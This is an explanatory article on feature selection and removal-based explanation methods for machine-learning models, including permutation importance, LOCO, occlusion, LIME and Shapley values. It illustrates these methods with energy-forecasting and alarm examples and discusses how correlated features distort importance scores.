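# Feature selection as an explanation of machine-learning models

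## What does it mean to explain a model by the inputs it uses?

Feature selection means picking out the inputs that matter from all those a machine-learning model could use. Engineers first used it to build better models. Researchers later applied it to finished models. They identify the few inputs on which a model's behaviour depends and offer that list as an explanation.

A model here is a function f that computes an output from features. A feature is one input, such as a column in a table, a pixel or a sentence of a prompt. For example, a property company might want to forecast how much energy each of its office buildings will use next year. It has a table with one row per building and columns for floor area, number of staff and last year's meter readings. A learning algorithm uses the table to adjust f until f(floor area, staff) is close to the readings. The model can then forecast a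 building's energy use from its floor area and number of staff. This forecast is the output, and the energy the building actually uses is the outcome. A good model's output is usually close to the outcome.

If f were a short formula, such as so many kilowatt-hours per square metre plus so many per person, it would need no further explanation. But many models in use have thousands of features and millions of adjusted numbers. People call such a model a black box because they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it turns one into the other. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that opacity depends on who is looking. A developer may be unable to trace the computation, a scientist may find no theory behind it, and a lay user may be unable to understand it in common-sense terms.

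### From better predictions to explanations

In the 1990s the aim of feature selection was accuracy. Real learning algorithms work from limited examples, so useless features can make them less accurate, whereas an ideal classifier that knew all the true probabilities would never do worse with more features. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, ran a standard decision-tree learner on an artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features. The resulting tree tested irrelevant features at five of its 15 branching points and got 24.3% of cases wrong. With only the three relevant features, the error fell to 11.1%.

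Kohavi and John propose the wrapper, which searches for the best subset of features by training a model on one subset, measuring its accuracy on data held back from training, and repeating this with other subsets. The search requires no knowledge of how the learning algorithm works, because it only runs the algorithm and scores the result. A filter picks features from the data before any training, for instance by how strongly each correlates with the outcome. Filters require little computation, but they ignore how the learning algorithm will use the features. Kohavi and John give the example of a filter that looks for the smallest set of features that is enough to determine the outcome of every training example. Given patient records that include social security numbers, it would choose the number alone, since that identifies each patient perfectly, and a model built on it would be useless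 for new patients.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) reports that few studies in 1997 used more than 40 features, but by 2003 gene-expression studies had between 6,000 and 60,000, often with fewer than 100 patients. Besides filters and wrappers, it describes embedded methods, which select features during training, as when a decision tree branches on some features and never on others. It lists three aims for selection: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process that generated the data.

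That last aim concerns the world, and Guyon and Elisseeff were wary of it. Most of the work they surveyed aimed to build good predictors. Near the end of their survey, they point out that observational data show only correlations, and that inferring from them which gene activated another takes "a leap of faith".

To explain a model f, only the target of feature selection has to change. The aim is now to find the features that help to predict f's output, rather than the meter reading. Demand for such explanations was growing. Afroogh and colleagues date explainable AI as an organised field to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, which funded methods for explaining black-box models after the fact. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) then used feature selection for this purpose in *Learning to Explain*. They trained a second network to choose, for each input, a fixed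 number of features that carry the most information about the model's output.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) has a formula that shows how little separates the two uses. For a given case x, find the smallest set S of features such that

F(y | x_S) = F(y | x).

The formula means that someone who knows only the features in S assigns the same probabilities to y as someone who knows all the features. F can be the distribution the data come from, in which case the formula identifies what is informative about buildings, or it can be a trained model, in which case the formula identifies what is informative about a piece of forecasting software. Feature selection is still used in both ways. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes it as a tool for interpreting labelled data and for explaining the predictions of black-box models.

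### Sets and scores, single predictions and whole models

A selected set, such as "floor area and staff, nothing else", lists features without showing how much each one matters. An importance score attaches a number to every feature, usually by removing the feature in some way and measuring what changes. Keeping the top few features always turns scores into a set, but it may be a poor one. For example, if the table also has a column for the number of rooms, floor area and rooms may both score near the top even though they carry much the same information. Guyon and Elisseeff also point out that a set chosen because it predicts well may leave out features that are relevant but redundant. So a feature's absence from a selected set is weak evidence that it is unrelated to the outcome.

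Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. Suppose f adds an allowance for staff only in buildings above 1,000 square metres. Changing the staff figure then changes the forecast for the headquarters but not for a small branch office. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define this distinction exactly in *Null importance*. A feature is globally irrelevant to f if some function of the other features alone gives the same output everywhere, and locally irrelevant at a point x if that holds in some neighbourhood of x. Global irrelevance implies local irrelevance at every point, but staff numbers are irrelevant at the branch office and still relevant to the model as a whole. A list for the whole model would include them, which would be wrong as an explanation of the branch office's forecast. Ellinson and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where the route to a diagnosis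 can differ between patients, so one list for the whole dataset may fit many of them badly. Chen and colleagues choose a separate small set for each prediction, which is called instance-wise selection.

Even then the word "important" stays ambiguous. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several meanings, which for the staff column come out roughly as follows:

- Do buildings with more staff tend to use more energy?
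- Does the staff figure add any information to what the other features already give?
- Would the best available model make larger errors without it?
- Does f give a different forecast when the figure changes?
- Would energy use change if the company hired more people?

They treat these as different scientific questions, which is a stronger claim than calling them rival estimates of one quantity. The answer for a feature can be yes to one question and no to another without either answer being wrong. The question about f concerns its output, while the others concern the outcome, and of those only the hiring question is about what would change the outcome.

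### What moves the output and what moves the outcome

The cleanest way to keep the two apart comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They give every feature two versions: the true property of the object, and the value that someone feeds to the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, which is why people forget that there are two. For the energy model the chain runs

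people in the building → figure in the staff column → forecast.

If someone enters 400 in the staff column for a building with 40 staff, the forecast may jump, but the building's electricity use will not change. If the building actually hires 360 more people and nobody updates the table, electricity use may well rise while the forecast stays the same.

A model's inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues concede that this sounds trivial, but it is the only causal knowledge needed to answer the output question. We can find out whether f responds to the staff column by running f with different figures in that column, without knowing whether office workers use energy. In a footnote, they specify that their Y is the system's output, not a property of the external world. Work on causes commonly uses the same letter for the outcome, which can confuse readers who move between the two literatures.

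The outcome question is harder to answer, because someone has to either change real buildings or make assumptions about how the data arose.

The statistician Leo Breiman had earlier made a similar distinction between a model and what it models. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he pictured nature as a black box, with features going in and outcomes coming out, and the model as a second box that imitates it. Conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, and they may be wrong if the imitation is poor. Breiman was criticizing statisticians who read regression coefficients as facts about the world. In one study of faculty salaries, the gender coefficient in a linear regression was statistically significant, and people accepted that as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear model suited the question.

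Breiman judged models by their accuracy on new cases. He held that an accurate model, even an opaque one, can give more reliable information about nature than a simple model that fits badly. A model that cannot predict energy use is indeed a bad guide to anything about energy use. But the new cases here are buildings sized and staffed in the usual way. If staff numbers rise in strict proportion to floor area, a model that uses only staff numbers and a model that uses only floor area will make the same predictions for every such building, and both can be accurate. Their predictions would differ for a building where the staff had doubled but the floor area had not changed, and the test data contain no such building.

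Afroogh and colleagues argue that, by default, explainable AI explains the model and not the world. They also think researchers encourage the opposite reading by speaking of "reasons" and "decision factors" and by seeking the trust of doctors and other experts whose concern is the world. In one of their examples, a system assigned brain-scan protocols from text. Deleting the words that an explanation method had highlighted made the system much worse, so those words mattered to its output. But experts who reviewed the highlights found that many clinically decisive terms were missing and generic ones were highlighted instead. Afroogh and colleagues leave open whether the system relied on the wrong words or the method described it badly.

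The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that confusing attribution with causal effect is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. It also says that most attribution scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which seems to contradict Janzing and colleagues. The disagreement is probably about whether the change is made to the model's input or to an actual building. Changing a number in the input requires no assumptions about how a building's features affect one another. Those assumptions are needed to work out how changing the building itself would affect the forecast, because its other features may change as a result.

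### Interventions, confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal questions are easier to handle with diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. An intervention sets a variable from outside, and the notation do(X = x) marks it off from merely observing that X has the value x. Suppose that larger buildings house more people and also need more heating:

staff ← floor area → energy use.

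Someone who observes that a building has 100 staff learns that it is probably large, and so expects high energy use on that ground alone. Someone who moves 100 people into a building has not made it any larger. In Janzing and colleagues' treatment, the difference lies in which average one takes. To predict the effect of do(staff = 100), take the expected energy use at 100 staff for each floor area, and average over the floor areas of all buildings. To predict from an observation, average over the floor areas of those buildings that have 100 staff. (The first recipe is right only if floor area, or something else already in the average, accounts for every common cause.)

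Floor area is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. The tutorial pages of DAGitty, a tool for drawing such diagrams, add the condition that the path from the confounder to the outcome must not run through the variable under study. A recruitment budget that affects energy use only through the number of staff is therefore not a confounder, even though it is a cause of both.

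A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. For example, if staff affect energy use by switching on computers, the number of computers switched on is a mediator. All of the effect may pass through the mediator, or only part of it.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Suppose that a city audits buildings that are old or that use a lot of energy:

age → audit ← energy use.

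Even if age and energy use are unrelated across the city, they are related among audited buildings, because a new building that was audited was probably chosen for its high use. The association comes from knowing the value of the collider, which here is whether a building was audited.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, used diagrams of this sort to show where helping a prediction and changing an outcome come apart. They define the effect of a feature as E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)], where Y is the outcome and X is on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is the average change in the outcome when someone moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. They simulated data from five small diagrams, trained a predictive model, and set each feature's importance score, based on Shapley values (its contribution averaged over all the orders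 in which features could be added), beside its effect. With buildings in place of their abstract variables, the results look like this:

| Feature | Place in the diagram | High importance score? | Would changing it change energy use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | direct cause of energy use | yes | yes |
| Staff, if people used no energy | shares a cause, floor area, with energy use | no | no |
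| Computers switched on | mediator between staff and energy use | yes | yes |
| Staff, if they act only through computers | cause behind the mediator | no | yes |
| Electricity bill | effect of energy use | yes | no |
| Audit | collider | yes | no |

The low score for staff in the second row depends on the data also having a column for floor area. Without that column, the number of staff would be the best available proxy for size, so its score would rise, even though hiring would still not affect the meter reading. The fourth row is the most likely to mislead a manager who wants to save energy, because the low-scoring feature is one the company could usefully change.

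Choosing the right row takes knowledge that the data may not contain. Flaxman and colleagues note that when all relationships are linear and the noise follows a bell curve, it is generally impossible to tell from observed correlations which way a causal arrow points. A table of bills and meter readings would fit "the bill drives consumption" as well as "consumption drives the bill". We can rule out the first because we know how an electricity company calculates a bill.

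## How are features removed, and how does removal give a ranking?

A large family of explanation methods takes information away from a model and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Sorting the features by the size of the change gives a ranking. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Feature importance explanations*, introduce these methods by comparing them to finding out which part of a scan a doctor relies on by covering one region at a time and asking for the diagnosis again.

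*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods that work this way and describes each by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. *Removal-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022) compares two older examples, permutation importance and image occlusion. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for models made of many decision trees, shuffles one column of a table and measures the rise in error over the whole dataset. Image occlusion, which came later from work on neural networks, blanks out part of a picture and measures the change in output for that picture alone. Both methods remove one feature at a time, and they differ only in how they remove it and what they measure.

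The choices are independent, so changing any one gives a new method. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter version of the same work, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) regard every untried combination as a viable method. But the framework alone does not determine which combination answers a given question, and a difference in any one choice can give the same feature two different importance scores.

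### Ways to remove a feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing. The energy model f(floor area, staff) needs two numbers, so removing the staff figure means either replacing it with something else or changing the model. Let f_S(x) be the output for case x when the model has only the features in the set S. Covert and colleagues require f_S to agree with f when every feature is present. They also require that the values of removed features not affect f_S, so once the staff figure is removed, two buildings with the same floor area must get the same forecast.

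The method that takes the least computation is to replace the feature with a fixed value, called a baseline, such as zero for a number or a grey patch for part of a picture. *Feature Attribution* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026) gives a small example. For the case (3, 8, 2, 5), removing the last two features with a baseline of 9 means running f(3, 8, 9, 9). This takes a single run, but the result depends on the baseline, and zero is an ordinary value in many columns. Setting a building's staff count to zero, for example, gives the forecast for an empty building rather than a forecast that ignores how many people work there.

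Replacing a feature with its mean seems more neutral, and in a linear model it gives exactly the same output as filling in every value from the data and averaging the outputs. In other models the two outputs can differ greatly. Suppose again that f adds an allowance for staff only in buildings above 1,000 square metres, and that half the company's buildings measure 500 square metres and half 2,000. The mean is 1,250, so replacing floor area with its mean gives every building the full staff allowance, while averaging the outputs over the actual sizes gives half of it.

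Random draws avoid this problem. The analyst keeps the features in S, fills in the others from elsewhere in the table, runs f, and averages over many draws:

f_S(x) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

In Acharya and de Raaij's example, this is the average of f(3, 8, 1, 2), f(3, 8, 5, 5) and so on down the table. The replacement is marginal because the rows are chosen without regard to the 3 and the 8; conditional replacement would use only rows that begin with 3 and 8. Methods also differ in where the replacement values come from. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, takes the values of all the removed features from one row, while the QII method draws each value separately. The 2010 version of IME draws uniformly from each feature's range. If nearly all of a company's buildings are under 2,000 square metres but one has 50,000, most uniform draws will be larger than every building except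 that one.

Retraining needs no stand-in value, because the learning algorithm builds a new model from a table without the column. But as Covert and colleagues point out, the new model's predictions are not based on f. Suppose f relies on floor area and the table also has the number of rooms. A model retrained without floor area may use the number of rooms instead and predict almost as well. That would be evidence that the data contain a substitute for floor area, but not that f did not use floor area.

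An analyst can also train a model to accept missing inputs. During training, the algorithm blanks out random features, so the model learns to treat a blank as "unknown" and to make the best forecast it can from the rest. If f was not trained this way, an analyst can train a second model, a surrogate, to reproduce f's outputs from incomplete inputs. The quality of the explanation then depends on how well the surrogate imitates f. Several methods that learn to select features use one of these two approaches.

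Some common techniques do not fully remove a feature. Blurring a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. LIME, a method from 2016, replaces a category in a table with a different one chosen at random. In a yes/no column this always flips the answer, so the supposedly removed value still determines what the model receives. Covert and colleagues say both techniques fail their second condition.

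### Measuring the output or the error

The next choice is which model behaviour to measure. Let v(S) be that behaviour when the model has only the features in S. To explain a single forecast, v(S) can be the output f_S(x). To explain accuracy, v(S) is the negative of the average error over the dataset, so that useful features raise it. A mixed option measures how far f_S(x) departs from the full output f(x), without using the outcome.

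This choice determines whether a score measures only the effect on the output or also takes the outcome into account. Suppose a badly trained f adds a few megawatt-hours for each unit of the last digit of a building's postcode, which is unrelated to energy use. Shuffling that digit among new buildings changes nearly every forecast, but the average error stays about the same because the additions were already wrong at random. The digit's error-based score will therefore be close to zero even though f depends on it, while its output-based score will be large. The error-based score is better for learning which columns help the company to forecast, and the output-based score is better for auditing f for things it ought not to use.

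### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest summary removes each feature by itself from the full set, which gives the leave-one-out score:

a_i = v(all features) − v(all features except i).

Permutation importance, LOCO and occlusion all have this form.

To compute permutation importance for feature j, an analyst goes through these steps:

1. Run the trained model on n cases and record its average error.
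2. Shuffle column j, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the same model again and record the new average error.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

With L for the loss, the measure of error on a single case, this is

PI_j = (1/n) Σ L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled)) − (1/n) Σ L(y, f(x)).

Suppose three offices have 10, 20 and 60 staff, and a model correctly forecasts their energy use at 2 megawatt-hours per person, or 20, 40 and 120. Its error is zero. If a shuffle puts the staff figures in the order 60, 10, 20, the forecasts become 120, 20 and 40. The squared errors are 10,000, 400 and 6,400, and their average, 5,600, is the importance score. The score depends on the shuffle. Over the six possible orders, it ranges from 0, when the order is unchanged, to 6,667, with an average of 3,733. Analysts therefore often average over several shuffles, especially with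 small datasets. The method needs little computation. With one shuffle per feature, it takes one pass over the data to find the original error and one more for each feature, with no retraining.

LOCO deletes the column and trains a new model without it. Raskutti and colleagues give the quantity that it estimates when data are unlimited:

LOCO_j = R*(without j) − R*(with all features),

where R* is the lowest expected error that any model of the chosen type can reach. The words "of the chosen type" matter. Suppose that every building is square, that energy use is proportional to floor area, and that the table has columns for side length and floor area. A linear model without the floor-area column cannot square the side length, so its error rises and floor area gets a positive score. A flexible model can do the squaring for itself, and then floor area scores zero. (Raskutti and colleagues prove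 the general point with a similar example.) LOCO is also slower than permutation, since it takes d + 1 rounds of training. For a small regression this is nothing, but for a large neural network with thousands of inputs it is out of the question.

Occlusion explains one prediction. It runs the model on the whole picture, covers one region, runs it again, and takes the difference in the output for the class of interest:

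a_i = f(x) − f(x with region i set to zero or grey).

A region's score is positive if the region raised the output and negative if it lowered the output, so an analyst must choose whether to rank by the score or by its absolute value. Explaining a prediction from d features takes d + 1 runs of the model. A 224 by 224 pixel image needs 50,177 runs if each pixel is a feature, but only 197 if the features are square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) cites a related method that could take hours for a single image.

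Removing larger patches takes less computation, but it changes the explanation. When Ancona and colleagues covered the same picture with grey squares of different sizes, only the larger squares gave a map that concentrated on the main subject. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing one of them has little effect on the network's output. Neither map is wrong, since each measures the effect of removing a different amount of the picture.

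A removal score also differs from a measure of sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues take a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Extra money raises the forecast far more if it goes into the second investment. But if someone has put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, setting the first to zero lowers the forecast by 1,050 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 500, so occlusion ranks the first higher. Occlusion measures what each investment contributes compared with having none of it, so its ranking is a poor guide to where to invest more.

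### What permutation importance measures in a linear model

For a linear model we can work out the permutation score exactly. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove a formula for f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d when least squares chooses the coefficients and the error is the squared error. Divided by the number of cases, their result is

expected PI_j = 2β_j² × Var(x_j).

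Replacing x_j with a shuffled value x_j′ changes the output by β_j(x_j′ − x_j). The squared error then changes by β_j²(x_j′ − x_j)², plus a term that multiplies the old error by the change in output. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so the second term averages to zero. The average increase in squared error is therefore β_j² times the average squared gap between a value and one picked at random from the same column. That average squared gap is twice the variance, so the increase is 2β_j² Var(x_j). For the three offices, β is 2 and the variance of the staff figures is 466.7, so the formula gives 3,733, the same as averaging over the six shuffles.

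Hooker and Mentch tried permutation importance on simulated data with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, which makes the variance 1/12. The formula gives these scores for the coefficients they used:

| Coefficient β | Expected permutation importance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.167 |
| 1.2 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 |

The order is the order of the coefficients, but the distances are not. A feature with 1.5 times the coefficient gets 2.25 times the score, so it would be a mistake to read these scores as shares of influence. When Hooker and Mentch generated the features independently, random forests and neural networks ranked them in the same order as the linear model did. (Most of their paper is about how this agreement breaks down when features are correlated.)

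The score depends on the data as well as on f, because the formula includes the variance. If all of a company's offices have nearly the same ceiling height, ceiling height will score near zero even if its coefficient is large. The choice of units doesn't affect the score, because switching floor area to square feet multiplies the variance by some factor and divides β² by the same factor.

The formula also depends on the coefficients having been set by least squares and the error being measured on the training data. If f gives some weight to a column that is useless for prediction, like the postcode digit, its errors on new data are correlated with that column, because using the column causes part of the error. The second term in the argument then cancels the first instead of vanishing, so the expected score is zero.

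Hooker and Mentch show that in a linear model the LOCO score of x_j is approximately β_j² times the variance that remains in x_j after the other features have predicted as much of it as they can. If the features are independent, the others predict none of it, and the score is β_j² × Var(x_j), exactly half the permutation score (0.083 instead of 0.167 when β_j is 1). The permutation score is twice as large because a shuffled column gives the original model wrong values that vary themselves, whereas a model retrained without the feature in effect uses the feature's average. If the other features account for nine tenths of the variance of x_j, the LOCO score falls to a tenth of its value, about 0.008, while the permutation score of the linear model stays at 0.167. The LOCO score falls because the retrained model can use the other features as a substitute for x_j, and the permutation score stays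 high because this particular f does not use that substitute.

### When either feature is enough, or both are necessary

Removing one feature at a time can completely miss a model's dependence on its features. Suppose a fire alarm model has two inputs, smoke and heat, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if either or both are 1. We want to explain its output when both inputs are 1, and we remove an input by setting it to 0.

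Without smoke, heat still triggers the alarm, so the output stays at 1 and smoke scores 1 − 1 = 0. Heat scores 0 for the same reason. A leave-one-out ranking would therefore place both sensors level with an input that the model never uses. We could instead start from nothing and add one feature alone:

a_i = v(i alone) − v(no features).

Now smoke scores 1 − 0 = 1, and so does heat. Suppose instead that the output is 1 only if there is both smoke and heat. Removing either one turns the alarm off, so leave-one-out scores both at 1. Adding either one alone does nothing, so add-one scores both at 0. The two methods' scores have swapped because leave-one-out measures whether a feature is necessary given all the others, while add-one measures whether it is sufficient by itself.

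A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when it is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added one by one. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members and v(S) is what the group S earns. In the OR model, the first sensor added changes v by 1 and the second by 0. In the AND model, the first changes v by 0 and the second by 1. Each sensor comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both models.

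| Score for each sensor | Smoke OR heat | Smoke AND heat |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0 | 1 |
| Add one alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value shows a dependence in both models, but it does not distinguish "either suffices" from "both are needed". Someone deciding whether the building is still safe when one detector fails needs that distinction. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) treats v(S) as a measure of how sufficient the feature set S is for the output. The Shapley value is then a feature's average contribution to sufficiency, so the paper adds a separate measure of necessity.

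Another remedy is to score pairs. The quantity

v(both) − v(smoke) − v(heat) + v(neither)

is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested the problem on neural networks that they had trained on artificial data made from AND and OR rules. They included inputs with no bearing on the answer. None of the methods with one score per input captured all the necessary information in every scenario, and many gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero. Scores for pairs were better at distinguishing the logical relations. The price is a longer explanation, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

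The Shapley value does better when a model combines AND and OR. Suppose the alarm sounds if the power is on AND there is either smoke OR heat, and all three inputs are 1. Leave-one-out gives power a score of 1 and the sensors 0. Adding one feature alone gives all three a score of 0. Acharya and de Raaij work through a voting problem with the same structure, where the Shapley values are 2/3 for the indispensable member and 1/6 for each of the others. Leave-one-out also ranks power first, but only the Shapley value gives the sensors a nonzero score.

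In general, for d features,

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − 1 − |S|)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The values always add up to v(all features) − v(no features), so they divide a forecast's whole departure from the baseline among the features. Features that contribute equally to every set get equal values, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and adding two games together adds their values. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, explain that no other way of sharing the credit has all these properties. Covert and colleagues argue on such grounds that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation of the available summaries. The properties do make it a consistent way to share credit. But as the alarm shows, a fair division of credit can leave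 out how the features work together, and no property on the list requires a method to report that.

### The cost of trying every combination

With d features there are 2^d sets to evaluate. Twenty features give 1,048,576 sets, and thirty give more than a billion. If each set needs 100 random draws to fill in the missing features, explaining one forecast with twenty features takes over 100 million model runs. Covert and Lee put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

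In practice, people estimate Shapley values, for example by averaging the credits over a sample of the orders instead of all of them. Each sampled order takes about one run per feature for each draw. The TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values in a time that does not grow exponentially with the number of features. People can also train a separate network to output approximate Shapley values in one pass, which moves most of the computation into training.

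LIME takes a different route to a score. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with a different set of features removed, and runs f on all of them. It then fits an additive model, in which every feature that is present contributes a fixed amount b_i, by minimising

Σ π(S) × (b₀ + sum of b_i for i in S − v(S))² + penalty.

The fitted amounts b_i are the scores. The weights π(S) determine how much each copy counts in the fit, and the optional penalty pushes small scores to zero to keep the explanation short.

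Covert and colleagues show that, without the penalty, LIME reproduces several other methods, depending on those weights. It gives the leave-one-out scores if only the full set and the sets missing one feature have weight, and the add-one scores if only the empty set and the single-feature sets do. A particular weighting that favours very small and very large sets gives the Shapley values, and KernelSHAP uses this fact to estimate them by regression. For the OR alarm, LIME can therefore give each sensor 0, 1 or 1/2 without any change to f or to the case, so a report of LIME scores is incomplete without the weights.

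With equal weights, each sensor gets a score of one half in both alarms. When both inputs are present, the true output is 1 for both alarms, but the fitted model predicts 1.25 for OR and 0.75 for AND. These errors are worth reporting alongside the scores because they distinguish the two alarms, which the scores do not.

The comparison of the main methods below includes the computation each needs for d features. For LIME and for SHAP, which is the best-known software for Shapley values, the figures assume no sampling.

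| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | shuffle a column | error over a dataset | leave one out | d + 1 passes over the data |
| LOCO | retrain without the column | error over a dataset | leave one out | d + 1 trainings |
| Occlusion | zero or grey patch | one output | leave one out | d + 1 runs per case |
| LIME | default values or random draws | one output | additive fit | 2^d sets per case |
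| SHAP | random draws | one output | Shapley value | 2^d sets per case |

### Redundant features

Even with unlimited computing power and perfect models, LOCO and the Shapley value can put features in a different light. Raskutti and colleagues use a chain to make the point. In the energy example it might be

staff employed → people present → computers switched on → energy use.

Suppose that, on a suitable scale, the number of staff has a variance of 1, and each later quantity equals the one before it plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Let v(S) be the variance in energy use that the best possible prediction from S accounts for. Staff alone accounts for 1, people present for 2 and computers for 3. Once a model has the number of computers, the other two add nothing.

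The LOCO scores are therefore 0 for staff, 0 for people present and 1 for computers. Computers scores only 1 because the model can use people present in its place. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Staff gets some credit here because it helps in the orders where it is added first. A company that wants to stop collecting a column should consider those with a LOCO score of zero, but it should drop one and recompute the scores before dropping another. If two columns are identical, each scores zero, yet deleting both could ruin the forecast. Covert and colleagues likewise criticize leave-one-out because it can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter a great deal together.

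*MinShap* (2026) describes this as a trade-off. Shapley values are stable but can be positive for redundant features, while methods such as LOCO aim to detect redundancy but can be unstable. The paper proposes scoring a feature by its smallest contribution to any set instead of its average contribution. In the chain this gives 0, 0 and 1, the same as LOCO. Raskutti and colleagues explain that the score's guarantee requires that a feature which adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to any larger set containing it. This condition fails, for example, if a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time at random. Neither switch's position alone helps predict the light, but together they determine it, so each switch's smallest contribution is zero even though neither is redundant.

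## What should stand in for a removed feature when features are correlated?

Shuffling a column keeps each value realistic by itself but can put it in a row where it makes no sense. Suppose that staff numbers in a company's buildings closely follow floor area. After a shuffle, the staff column may show 400 people in a 200-square-metre branch office and six in the headquarters. The model f then extrapolates, meaning that it computes forecasts for inputs unlike any in its training data. Training brings f close to the right answer for ordinary buildings, but its forecast for a branch office with 400 staff depends on how the learning algorithm happens to fill regions without data. That forecast still counts as much as any other in the importance score.

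Some of the shuffled cases could not exist. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model has columns for both sex and pregnancy, scoring pregnancy by shuffling it means running the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of children under 16 with driving licences.

Shapley values computed with marginal replacement have the same problem, since marginal replacement could also give the branch office 400 staff. Conditional replacement avoids this by drawing the staff figure from other buildings of about 200 square metres. Some researchers still consider conditional replacement a mistake, because it can give credit to features that f never uses.

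### A test with known coefficients

In the ten-feature simulation by Hooker and Mentch, the outcome follows a known formula:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise.

Hooker and Mentch tested whether linear models, random forests and neural networks would still agree on the ranking of features when some were correlated. They gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9 and left the other features independent. They simulated 2,000 observations, trained the three kinds of model, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

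The first five features have the same coefficient and the same spread, so they should tie. They did in the linear models, but the random forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is 1.2.

More data fixed this only when the correlation was weak. In a second test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so they should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅, and varied the number of observations from 100 to 5,000. With few observations, even a modest correlation raised the pair above the other three. With a strong correlation, the pair's rank fell as the data grew but was still too high at 5,000.

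The linear models did well because the true relationship here is a straight line. Their output also continues in a straight line into regions without data, so their predictions are right even for unrealistic cases. This may not hold elsewhere.

The result for neural networks may depend on how well they fit. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and again found inflated scores for x₁ and x₂ in forests, but the scores from its networks stayed close to those for independent features. These networks accounted for about 99% of the variance in new data, so they had probably learned something close to the true linear relationship.

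### Why a forest gives credit to a feature that does nothing

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree cuts the range of the features into rectangles, called leaves, and its output for a case is the average outcome of the training examples in the same leaf. The forest therefore has an output for every possible case, even one far from any training example.

Hooker and Mentch show the consequence with a smaller problem. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise. The other feature, x₂, has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The training points therefore lie in a band along the diagonal, from the corner where both features are low to the corner where both are high, and the other two corners are almost empty.

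Suppose a training point at (0.1, 0.1) has an outcome of about 0.1. If a shuffle changes x₂ to 0.9, the point moves to (0.1, 0.9), a corner with no training points. The correct output is still about 0.1. But a leaf that covers this corner has to be large enough to include some training points. In some trees, the leaf extends down the left side to points where both features are low, and the tree outputs about 0.1. In others, it extends along the top to points where both are high, and the tree outputs about 0.9. If a quarter of the trees are of the second kind, the forest outputs about 0.3. Changing x₂ has increased the error, so x₂ gets a positive score.

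A tree has leaves of the latter kind when it has split on x₂ instead of x₁. This does little harm on real cases, because x₂ predicts the outcome nearly as well as x₁. Random forests make such splits more common, because each split can use only a random subset of the features. The forest therefore does use x₂ as a substitute for x₁, but the shuffle greatly exaggerates how much this matters for cases that could really occur.

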